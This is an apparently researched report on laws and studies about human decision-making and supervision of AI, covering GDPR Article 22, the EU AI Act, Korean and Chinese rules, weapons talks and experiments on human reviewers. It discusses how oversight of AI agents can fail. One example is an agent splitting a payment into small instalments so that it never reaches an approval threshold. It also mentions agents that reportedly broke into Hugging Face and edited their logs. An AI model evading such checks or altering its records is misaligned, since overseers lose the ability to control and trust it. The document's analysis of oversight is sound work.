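The best-known rule of this kind is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

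A firm or public body may automate the decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, state her view and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide at least the same safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

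The exceptions to Article 22 remove much of the protection that its opening sentence seems to offer. Where an exception applies, a machine can make the first decision, and a human has to review it only if the person affected objects. If national law authorises automated benefit decisions, for example, the system can lawfully stop the disabled man's payments before any human has looked at his case.

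A firm might also try to avoid the article by having an employee approve every output, since the decision would then no longer be *solely* automated. The EU's data protection authorities anticipated this and advised that human involvement must be meaningful, not just a "token gesture". But they left open what happens when one company does the calculation and another makes the decision.

That was the issue in a German case about SCHUFA, a company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

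If SCHUFA was right, nobody owed her a full explanation, because SCHUFA had not made the decision and the lender that made it did not know how SCHUFA arrived at the score.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU closed this gap. It held that Article 22 applies when a decision is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects a person. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, and nobody disputed that the processing was solely automated. For the effect on the person, they relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. Where a score plays such a determining role, calculating it is itself an automated decision. The judges also described Article 22 as a "prohibition in principle", so a company can break it even if nobody complains.

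The ruling is useful because it tests the human's role by what usually happens. A loan officer's full authority to ignore the score does not help the scoring company if loan officers hardly ever use it. The same reasoning plausibly covers firms that rank job applicants for employers or rate tenants for landlords.

The judges did not say how often a bank must depart from the score before the score stops being decisive, so a bank could overrule a few each month for appearances. They also did not ban credit scoring, because Germany can authorise it by statute. The German court doubted that the existing statute was sufficient, since it regulates the use of scores but not their calculation.

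Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. Firms could use the contract exception even where a human could have made the same decision. The proposal is part of a larger package, and the member states agreed their position on that package in October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The EU institutions will negotiate next, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

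Finland's rule for public authorities goes further by reserving some decisions themselves for humans. Authorities may automate only those types of decision that need no case-by-case discretion, and they must identify these types in advance. For instance, an authority could automate a grant that depends only on age and income, but a human would have to decide whether a family's circumstances were exceptional. This was a natural line to draw when software could only apply fixed rules. Language models can now produce a reasoned view on whether circumstances are exceptional, so a defender of the rule needs a reason other than a machine's inability to produce such a view.

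### Refusals of health insurance

Rinehart counts seven American states that passed laws in the past year requiring human involvement in insurers' decisions on coverage or reimbursement. California passed such a law in 2024. It lets health insurers use AI to process requests for treatment, but only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or modify care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Under an Arizona law that took effect in July 2026, a medical director must review each such denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement.

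California's rule sensibly requires human review for refusals but not for approvals. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests a day and its software classifies 900 of them as plainly justified. The insurer can approve those within seconds, and its doctors need to examine only the other 100. Refusing treatment saves the insurer money, but a wrong refusal harms the patient, so the legislature has required human review where a mistake is most likely to go uncorrected.

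Texas chose stricter wording in its 2025 law, which forbids the firms that review treatment requests to let an automated system make an adverse decision "wholly or partly". A doctor who reads the software's recommendation and agrees with it complies with a law that forbids only decisions made *solely* by AI, but it is less clear whether that doctor complies with the Texas law. The stricter wording is harder to evade in principle, but it is also harder to enforce, because an inspector can't easily tell how much an AI-written summary influenced the doctor who read it.

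### Judges and ministers

Italy's AI law, Law 132 of September 2025, has one of the clearest rules reserving court decisions for humans. When courts use AI, the judge must still make every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings. AI may help with administrative tasks and with organising the courts' work.

A judge who let a model determine which of two witnesses was telling the truth would break this rule even if she wrote and signed the judgment herself. The breach would be hard to prove, because judges deliberate in private and litigants see only the published reasons. In practice, the rule depends largely on judges' own professional standards and on occasional mistakes that reveal they used a model, such as a citation to a case that does not exist.

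The arguments for human primacy are strongest here, especially the one about irreversibility. A court's ruling also binds people who never agreed to have that judge.

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement and promised that it would make public tenders free of corruption. Diella had previously been a virtual assistant on the government's website for online services. The president's decree on the new government did not appoint Diella to any office, but made Rama responsible for creating and operating the "virtual minister". Albania's constitution requires ministers to be eligible to sit in parliament, and only adult citizens are eligible.

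So Diella had no legal power of its own. It could not sign an order or vote in cabinet, and it could affect a tender only if officials acted on its output. But if officials gave every contract to the bidder Diella ranked first, the ranking would be the real decision by the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, although Article 22 protects individuals and does not apply in Albania. A rule about who may hold office would not prevent this, because officials would still hold every office.

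### Human control of weapons

With weapons, it is hard even to say which decision a human should make. Since 2014, states have discussed lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Their expert group's working draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes such a weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". Under this definition, no human chooses the individual target.

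Campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) call for "meaningful human control". The draft uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Neither phrase has an agreed definition, but the draft lists measures that give the second one some content:

- A human assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command.
- The people responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for example through limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.
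- The weapon cannot significantly change its mission without human intervention.
- People can deactivate it in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy air-defence radars. She limits it to a ten-kilometre square, two hours and three strikes. She never sees the radars it hits. She has decided on a class of targets, and the drone has applied her decision to particular objects.

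States disagree about whether this is enough. In 2025, the chair of the talks asked them whether people could exercise control indirectly, before the system selects a target (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). According to a UN transcript, Turkey's delegate interpreted the wording as creating no new legal standard and not requiring constant direct control.

Much depends on whether the facts behind the commander's decision still hold when the weapon fires. They are more likely to change during two months over a city than during two hours over open sea. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops temporarily. An army may attack the bus while it is used for that purpose, but not after it returns to civilian use. A tank remains a military object throughout. The ICRC therefore wants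 to restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. Earlier drafts included this limit, but negotiators removed it.

The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded immediately stops being a lawful target, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would reliably avoid attacking that soldier. Its two proposals seem more useful than another attempt to define "meaningful", because a commander can tell from them which missions are forbidden.

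António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted negotiations on a treaty on autonomous weapons to begin by the end of 2026. At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November, seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, asked for a mandate to negotiate binding rules. They failed because the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The parties told the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

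ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief called the agreement a "significant achievement". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to one. Those states could negotiate a treaty outside the UN talks, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. It would bind only the states that joined, and the leading developers of AI weapons would probably stay out.

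Governments reached agreement more quickly on nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them. This was an easy promise for both governments, since leaders want to keep that decision for themselves, and a nuclear launch is a single decision, whereas a drone war involves thousands. The statement isn't a treaty, has no means of verification, and doesn't cover the systems that inform the decision. A president with ten minutes to respond to an AI assessment that missiles are on their way would still formally decide, much as the loan officer does.

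Courts in the United States have been hearing a related dispute over whether a supplier may insist on limits that the law does not impose. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California held that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. The court accepted that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

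Whoever wins, a supplier's terms are an unreliable way to keep weapons under human control. The company can change them, the government can buy from a competitor, and voters have no say in either choice. A statute would set one rule for every supplier.

### Whether being human is a qualification

One objection to all these rules is that they protect the people who currently do the work. A licence that keeps out drone operators benefits surveyors whether or not it makes maps more accurate. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored the state's insurance bill. And if a rule requires human involvement however well the machine performs, the profession has no reason to admit that the machine has become better.

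Ida Koivisto, a professor of public law at the University of Helsinki, finds what she calls "new humans" in European technology regulation, according to *Humans as a Legal Technology* (2026), Leiden University's account of one of her lectures. These are abstract figures, distinct from the civil servants and bureaucrats already familiar in public law. Article 22, for example, provides for "human intervention" but requires only that the person be human, not that they have any training, rank or knowledge of the case.

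EU law lets a person object that software alone decided her case, but gives her no right to object that a human did. If she suspects that the officials in her local office turn down people with foreign names, she can't insist that software decide instead. Legislators know that officials are sometimes tired, biased or hurried, yet they seem to assume, without having compared human decisions with software's, that a human improves a decision.

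The reply to this objection depends on why the rule exists. Some rules reserve a decision for humans because humans make it better, or because nobody has yet shown that a machine makes it as well. These rules should end when the evidence changes, and it is a fair objection that they often last longer. Other rules are based on authority. Italians can reasonably want a human judge even if software makes fewer mistakes, because a judge has to answer for her rulings and belongs to the community whose law she applies. Better software doesn't weaken the case for such a rule, just as a foreign lawyer's brilliance doesn't entitle him to a seat in parliament.

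This reply works where a decision binds people who did not choose the decision-maker, such as defendants, benefit claimants and civilians near a battlefield. It does little to justify the rules on surveying, where customers choose the drone operator and can have the map checked. The Californian insurance rule falls between these cases. It gives doctors work, but a rule written mainly for their benefit would have required them to make the approvals too.

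Koivisto's point about qualifications could also be used to improve Article 22. Italy's law assigns the decision to a judge, who has legal training, must give reasons and whose decisions can be appealed. Article 22 could likewise require that the person who intervenes has the authority to reverse the decision, has access to the file and must give reasons. That person's authority would then come from an office with duties, and being human would be only one requirement for holding it.

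### Releasing a decision in stages

For reservations based on competence, Utah is trying a way to find out when they should end. On 5 October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The state had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. The new system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Becker's Hospital Review describes the stages in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026):

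| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

A human decides only in the first stage. From the 101st patient onwards, the machine decides and the physician supervises, so the rule then falls into a different one of Rinehart's categories.

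The design suits the irreversibility argument, which supports delay only if people learn something in the meantime. If the physician finds no serious error in Utah's first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be about 3%, because at that rate a run of 100 without a serious error happens about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). After 500 reviews without a serious error, the same reasoning lowers the upper limit to about 0.6%. If a serious error affects one patient in 1,000, there is about a 61% chance that it won't occur among 500 patients. These figures assume that the physician notices every error.

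For acne creams that is probably good enough, because most mistakes cause a rash and the patient can stop using the cream. For a drug that can cause liver failure in one patient in 1,000, the physician would need to review about 3,000 clean cases to rule out that rate with the same confidence.

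## Duties to supervise AI systems

Once the physician in Utah's pilot stops approving each prescription, patients depend on a duty to supervise the AI system. For such a duty to work, the rules must specify who owes it, which systems it covers, what the supervisor must be able to see and do, what records must be kept, and what happens after a breach. A gap in any of these can make the rest ineffective. For example, a hospital may appoint a supervisor for its AI system, but she can't do much if the software doesn't show the reasons for its outputs, and nobody will learn of her mistakes if the hospital keeps no record.

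The EU's AI Act sets out the most detailed duty to supervise AI systems. It divides the duty between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. The duty applies only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification. Annex I covers regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, in which AI performs a safety function. Most customer-service chatbots fall into neither group, so these rules don't require anyone to supervise them.

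### What the provider must build in

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official page with the current text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person who oversees the system must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
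- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system with a stop button or something similar

The provider can build these abilities into the system, tell the deployer which measures to take, or do both. The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, context and level of autonomy.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a human to approve each output. A system that makes ten thousand decisions overnight could in principle comply, provided that a competent person can monitor it and reverse its decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, is about whether a human took part in a particular decision.

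The clause on automation bias is the strangest of the five because it requires the provider to affect the state of mind of someone else's employee, whom the provider will probably never meet. A warning on the screen might satisfy the wording. A more serious provider could make the reviewer record her own opinion before she sees the system's output, but the article doesn't require this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily deal with requirements of this kind. It is much harder for an inspector to measure whether a reviewer is aware of her tendency to agree with a machine than whether a lift stops between floors, and a reviewer who is aware of the tendency may still not resist it.

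Article 14 is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The reason given in the act's preamble, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is that an incorrect match can have serious consequences for a person.

The word "separately" is important. If one checker accepts a false match 20% of the time, two independent checkers will both accept it only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). But if both see the same label reading "97% match", they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second checker will add much less protection. The rule also does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although a false match in these areas can lead to someone losing their liberty.

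### What the deployer must do

A provider can supply an override button, but reviewers will soon stop pressing it if their manager questions every use. The deployer's duties are meant to prevent this. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also tell people when a system listed in Annex III is used to make, or help make, decisions about them.

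"Authority" is the most useful word in that list, because an official who confirms every benefit refusal in ten seconds may still be competent. But the article lets deployers decide how to organise their staff and does not limit how many cases one person may oversee.

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the professional association IAPP, warns that firms tend to point to an organisation chart as proof of oversight. It recommends naming the reviewer, recording what they may decide and what triggers their intervention, and documenting what happens when the system behaves abnormally. This is sensible advice, because without these records an authority investigating a complaint two years later will have only a job title as evidence of oversight.

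The act puts these duties on firms and public bodies. The reviewer has no duties under it, although her employer can discipline her for careless work. A deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Standard Intelligence's *Deployer handbook*.

### The new timetable

These duties do not apply yet. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in Annex I products start on 2 August 2028. The regulation cites late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for the delay.

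Many systems will be exempt for longer, because the duties don't apply to a system already on the market when they start until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole type and model. If a provider sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can still sell identical copies in 2030, and neither it nor its customers will owe the duties in Articles 14 and 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exemption spares firms from rebuilding products designed under older rules, but it also gives them a reason to launch early and avoid changing the design. It is debatable whether routine retraining counts as a significant design change.

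The same regulation weakened a related duty. Firms previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI had sufficient "AI literacy". Now they must take measures to support its development but need not guarantee any particular level. Article 26 still requires training for people who oversee high-risk systems, so the change mainly affects other staff.

### South Korea's duty of management and supervision

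Firms in South Korea have had a duty to supervise "high-impact" AI since the AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. High-impact systems are those that may seriously affect life, physical safety or basic rights in areas listed in the act. These areas include nuclear plants, drinking water, loan screening and the assessment of schoolchildren, and the government can add others by decree, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*.

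Article 34 of the act requires "human management and supervision" of these systems and leaves the details to subordinate rules. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인* (a guideline on the duties of high-impact AI operators) reproduces the decree that sets out some of those details. A firm must publish the name and contact details of the person who supervises the system and keep evidence of its compliance for five years. The EU has no equivalent publication requirement. Publishing a name gives a rejected applicant someone to write to, but a firm could name a junior employee who has no power to change anything.

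The guideline isn't binding. Under it, supervision doesn't require watching the system around the clock, and a firm may choose to intervene constantly or only in exceptional cases, depending on the risk. Existing staff can supervise the system alongside other jobs. The ministry considers it more important that the firm has clearly defined who can intervene immediately when something goes wrong, and on what criteria.

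The duty falls on "AI business operators", a term that covers both developers and businesses that use their AI to offer a product or service. The law firm Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026) (on the act and the content industry) notes that someone who merely uses AI output in their own content is a user and has no such duties. That leaves some room for dispute over whether the duty covers a company that buys a system for internal use, but the ministry's guideline assumes that it covers a business that buys and runs a high-impact system.

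Under the decree, a business that buys an AI system and doesn't significantly change it can rely on the developer's work for risk management, explanations and user protection, but not for human supervision. So a hospital cannot answer a complaint by pointing out that the developer has its own supervisor.

The penalties are weak. A firm that neglects supervision faces an investigation and an order to correct the fault. It risks a fine only if it ignores the order, and the fine is at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a trivial sum for a large bank. The ministry also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. Compliance therefore depends for now on firms wanting to stay on good terms with the ministry.

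### China's rules and expert drafts

China has no general AI law, and *中國人工智能立法* ("AI legislation in China", 2026), by the legal scholar Sun Xiaoxia, treats the drafting of one as still to come. Narrower rules provide for human control, but for different purposes. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require platforms to set up mechanisms for human intervention, in a provision about promoting content that fits "mainstream values". This human control covers what a system shows people and does not protect them against the system. An official ethics code of 2021 is closer to the European idea. It calls for AI to remain under human control and for people to be able to suspend a system at any time, but it isn't binding. Since December 2023, developers of highly autonomous decision systems for uses that endanger safety or health have also had to pass an ethics review with a second round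 by outside experts. The review takes place before the system is in use, so it does not ensure that anyone supervises the system afterwards.

*人工智能法* ("AI law"; Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two complete draft laws, each written by a group of scholars. The Model Law 2.0, whose drafting was led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, makes human autonomy one of its general principles. It would require a licence for AI activities on a "negative list" and a simple filing for other services once they have enough users. The Scholars' Draft, by a group of seven universities, would impose extra duties on "critical AI", which includes AI used in critical infrastructure, AI with a major effect on people's life, liberty or dignity, and the most capable foundation models (general-purpose systems on which others build).

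According to the article, the extra duties concern a firm's organisation, risk assessment, disclosure and emergency response. A firm could meet such duties without giving any employee the power to overturn an output, so in this respect the drafts are weaker than Article 14. However, the Scholars' Draft would cover a foundation model because of its abilities, before anyone has decided what to use it for.

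Chinese academics have also proposed more exact rules. In *Human-controllable AI* (2025), Liu and Xu propose dividing authority by risk. AI could decide alone on routine matters such as data entry, would need human supervision for moderately risky ones such as moderating online content, and could only assist a human decision-maker in surgery or warfare. They add that an override must actually change the result, which is a useful test for any of the three systems.

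| | EU: AI Act | South Korea: AI Basic Act | China: rules and expert drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Applies from December 2027 (Annex III) and August 2028 (Annex I) | In force since January 2026 | Narrow rules in force; general law not yet drafted; scholars' drafts have no legal force |
| Who owes the duty | Provider and deployer | Developer, and businesses offering products or services based on its AI | Platforms under the 2022 rules; developers and providers under the drafts |
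| Systems covered | Listed uses and safety functions in products | High-impact AI in listed areas | Recommendation algorithms; "critical AI" or a negative list under the drafts |
| What the supervisor can do | Monitor, interpret, disregard, reverse, stop | Intervene on criteria the firm sets | Intervene in recommended content; suspend a system under the non-binding code |
| Record | Logs for at least six months | Evidence for five years; supervisor's name published | Risk assessment and disclosure under the Scholars' Draft |
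| Breach | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Correction order, then a fine of up to 30 million won | Depends on the rule; both drafts provide for legal liability, with exemptions |

So the EU has strong duties that nobody owes yet, and South Korea has a duty in force that costs little to break.

### What technical standards have to settle

Even when Article 14 applies, it does not specify how much explanation a reviewer needs or what counts as effective oversight. The EU leaves these matters to technical standards. At the Commission's request, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a set for the AI Act, including one on human oversight. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning one written at the Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal, its system is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. In July 2026 the standards had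 not yet been published. *The EU AI Act* (2026), a post on the blog Data Protection Report, described the delay as giving the standards bodies time to finish.

Ho-Dac and Martinez (2024), in *Contrôle humain de l'Intelligence Artificielle et normalisation technique* ("Human control of AI and technical standardisation"), compare standards with statutes. Elected politicians pass statutes, which bind everyone and are free to read. Private bodies adopt standards by consensus among interested parties, and these standards are voluntary, protected by copyright and normally available only for a fee. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in favour of public access to harmonised standards on toy safety, but someone turned down by a bank might still have to buy a standard to find out what supervision the bank's software was supposed to allow.

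The court has also held that choices which need political judgement belong to the legislature. It isn't obvious whether setting rules for oversight needs such judgement. A standard might have to specify how often a provider must test reviewers with planted errors, and what share the reviewers must catch. Setting that share at 50% would mean accepting that half of the wrong refusals will go through, so somebody should have to defend the figure in public, even though it looks like a question for engineers.

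There are good reasons not to put such figures in the act itself. Parliament has little expertise in interface design, and a number that suits a credit score would not suit a surgical robot. Standards bodies can also revise a figure faster than legislators. The act could reasonably set the result, such as a minimum rate of detected errors for each kind of use, and leave standards to describe how to achieve and measure it. Article 14 does neither, because its only measure of success is the word "effectively".

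The presumption also covers only the design requirements that providers must meet, whereas Article 26 governs how deployers behave. The Commission must issue guidelines on Article 26, but they create no presumption of compliance. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has meanwhile published its own *Human oversight guideline*, which goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph. Each employer could therefore still decide how many cases a reviewer handles, which probably affects the quality of oversight more than anything on the reviewer's screen.

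### A bank's loan-screening system

Suppose a software company launches a loan-screening system in 2028 and sells it to a Belgian bank. Annex III lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use, so Articles 14 and 26 both apply.

The provider knows that its model was trained mainly on data from salaried borrowers and tends to underrate the self-employed, and it must explain this to the bank. The provider's system should show the reviewer which factors lowered a score, and when she changes a refusal to an approval, the approval has to take effect. The provider may also instruct the bank to send every self-employed applicant to a reviewer, since only the bank can do this.

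The bank must choose a reviewer who understands lending, train her on the system and let her lend against its advice. It must follow the provider's instructions and check that the data it feeds in suits the purpose. If its records leave out freelance income, for example, the score will be wrong however good the model is. It must also tell applicants about the system. If refusals of self-employed people double after an update, the bank may have reason to think that the system threatens their rights, in which case it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authority. For banks, complying with financial law on internal governance counts as fulfilling the ordinary duty to monitor.

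For example, a reviewer at a bank checks a loan application from a self-employed plumber. The AI system scored him at 480, below the threshold of 500, because his income varies from month to month. His bank statements show that he earns about the same every year, so she approves the loan and records why. When she finds the same fault in ten more files, she reports it, because otherwise the bank would have no reason to suspend the system.

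How well this works depends largely on how much time the reviewers have. If the system recommends 600 refusals a day and the bank employs two reviewers, each with seven hours for the task, they have 84 seconds per file, which is not enough to read a year of bank statements. If the bank sends them only the 60 cases closest to the threshold, they have 14 minutes per case, but nobody looks at the other 540. Article 26 forbids neither arrangement outright. A court could hold that "necessary support" includes enough time, which seems the best reading, but no court has yet had to decide. If the reviewers almost never depart from the score, the bank may also have a problem under Article 22 of the GDPR.

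In Seoul, the same bank would have a duty to supervise its AI system today. It would have to publish the reviewer's name and contact details and keep its evidence for five years. Under the ministry's guideline, it would also be expected to have a procedure for objections, in which a human expert might reconsider the refusal. In China, the plumber could rely on the 2021 data protection law, which lets people refuse important decisions made solely by automated means. For finance, Sun would go further and put fair procedure, audits and protection against discrimination ahead of efficiency.

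### Agents that act between checks

A loan-screening system only produces a score, but a bank could use an AI agent that also requests documents, searches registers, negotiates terms with applicants and pays out the money. Suppose the agent takes 5,000 actions a day. Checking each one for two minutes would take 167 hours, or the full working day of about 21 people. If five of the actions are harmful and one reviewer checks a random 50, she has about a 5% chance of seeing any of the harmful ones.

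Article 14 requires oversight to match a system's autonomy, so an agent should have more oversight than a scoring tool. But it does not specify when a human must check the system, and being able to reverse an output is less useful once the agent has sent the money or disclosed a customer's file. The 2026 amendments mention "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, under emerging technologies that fit no other code. The code helps an authority find a qualified assessor but does not specify how a bank should supervise an agent.

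The act's list of uses also fits agents badly. If a European shop used an agent like Luna, which runs Andon Market in San Francisco, the shop's owner would have to supervise how the agent hires staff but not how it sets prices or signs supplier contracts. Sun criticises the EU for classifying systems by use and consequence while giving too little weight to their abilities, and expects this to leave highly autonomous systems under-regulated. The criticism seems right for agents, because one agent can switch between a high-risk task and an ordinary one within a minute.

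Supervision may become harder as agents improve. Liu and Xu observe that autonomous systems already act faster than people can react, which rules out direct supervision. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that people trust accurate systems more and then notice fewer of their failures. A reviewer who has seen an agent be right 999 times in a row has little reason to check the next action closely.

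A legislator could apply Liu and Xu's levels of authority to single actions instead of whole systems. The bank's agent might request documents freely and offer terms while a human checks a sample of the offers, but need a human's approval for any payment above €10,000. The reviewer would then spend time on actions where mistakes are expensive or permanent. The rule would also need a cap on total payments, because an agent that pays out €45,000 in 50 instalments of €900 never reaches the threshold. Reviewing single actions makes it harder to catch harm that builds up from many harmless-looking steps, and no list of dangerous actions will be complete.

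The bank could also have a second AI system watch the first and pass 20 suspicious actions a day to the reviewer. Article 14 seems to allow this, as long as a person can still understand and overrule what happens. She would then depend on the second system to choose what she sees, so somebody would have to test it regularly with planted violations. Both systems would also need logs that the agent cannot alter. Article 26 requires the bank to keep its logs for six months, but they would be a false record if the agent had edited them, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did, according to Suleyman.

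## How well human supervisors perform

Legal duties in Europe and South Korea to supervise AI are based on the assumption that a competent person with the power to overrule a system will correct a useful share of its mistakes. The experimental evidence for this is patchy, and human review becomes harder to justify as the systems improve.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set out what a supervisor needs to reduce risk. She must be able to change what the system does, know enough to see when she should, control her own attention and actions, and want what the role is meant to achieve. An override button guaranteed by statute doesn't help if she isn't looking. In 2018 a self-driving car with a human operator killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in the United States. According to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human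 oversight tests*, the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted the operator 0.2 seconds before the collision.

### Early doubts

In 2022 the American scholar Ben Green published a review of 41 policies on human oversight from around the world. Sterz and colleagues summarise criticism by Green and others. There was little evidence that people and AI systems could reliably decide better together than either would alone. Some people relied on a system too much and missed its faults, while others trusted their own judgement too much and overrode accurate outputs. Remedies such as training and confidence scores worked inconsistently. Green also feared that a nominal supervisor would make a poor system look acceptable, and he wanted evidence that people could oversee a system before any rule relied on them to do so.

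Two years later, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It tended to do better than both when the people alone had been better than the AI, and worse than the AI when the AI had been better. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) overstates this result by describing the teams as worse than either alone, since a team can do better than the person and still do worse than the AI.

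### Hiring and lending with AI advice

The largest recent test comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

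A third of the participants decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two systems equally, so the warning made no difference. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce bias over nationality. This suggests that an on-screen notice may do little to prevent automation bias, even if a provider uses one to meet the AI Act's clause on it.

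But the participants were not deferential. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Most would have earned more by always following either system. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals ignored much good advice and still absorbed some of the prejudice in the bad advice. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that public officials were similarly selective, trusting AI recommendations when these confirmed what they already thought.

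The generic AI in the experiment was also more accurate, at 92% against 85% in the banking task, so participants who wanted to earn more had a reason to follow it. This complicates the results but may make the experiment more realistic. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. Such a supervisor may know about the problem and have the power to correct it, but still lack what Sterz and colleagues call "fitting intentions".

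### Missing an agent's mistakes

A person using a hiring tool can compare its grade with her own impression, but an agent's supervisor has to find any errors in finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each supervise a coding agent through six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that made an automatic check fail in two others, and contained an error that the check did not detect in the remaining two. The instructions stated that passing the check did not guarantee correct code.

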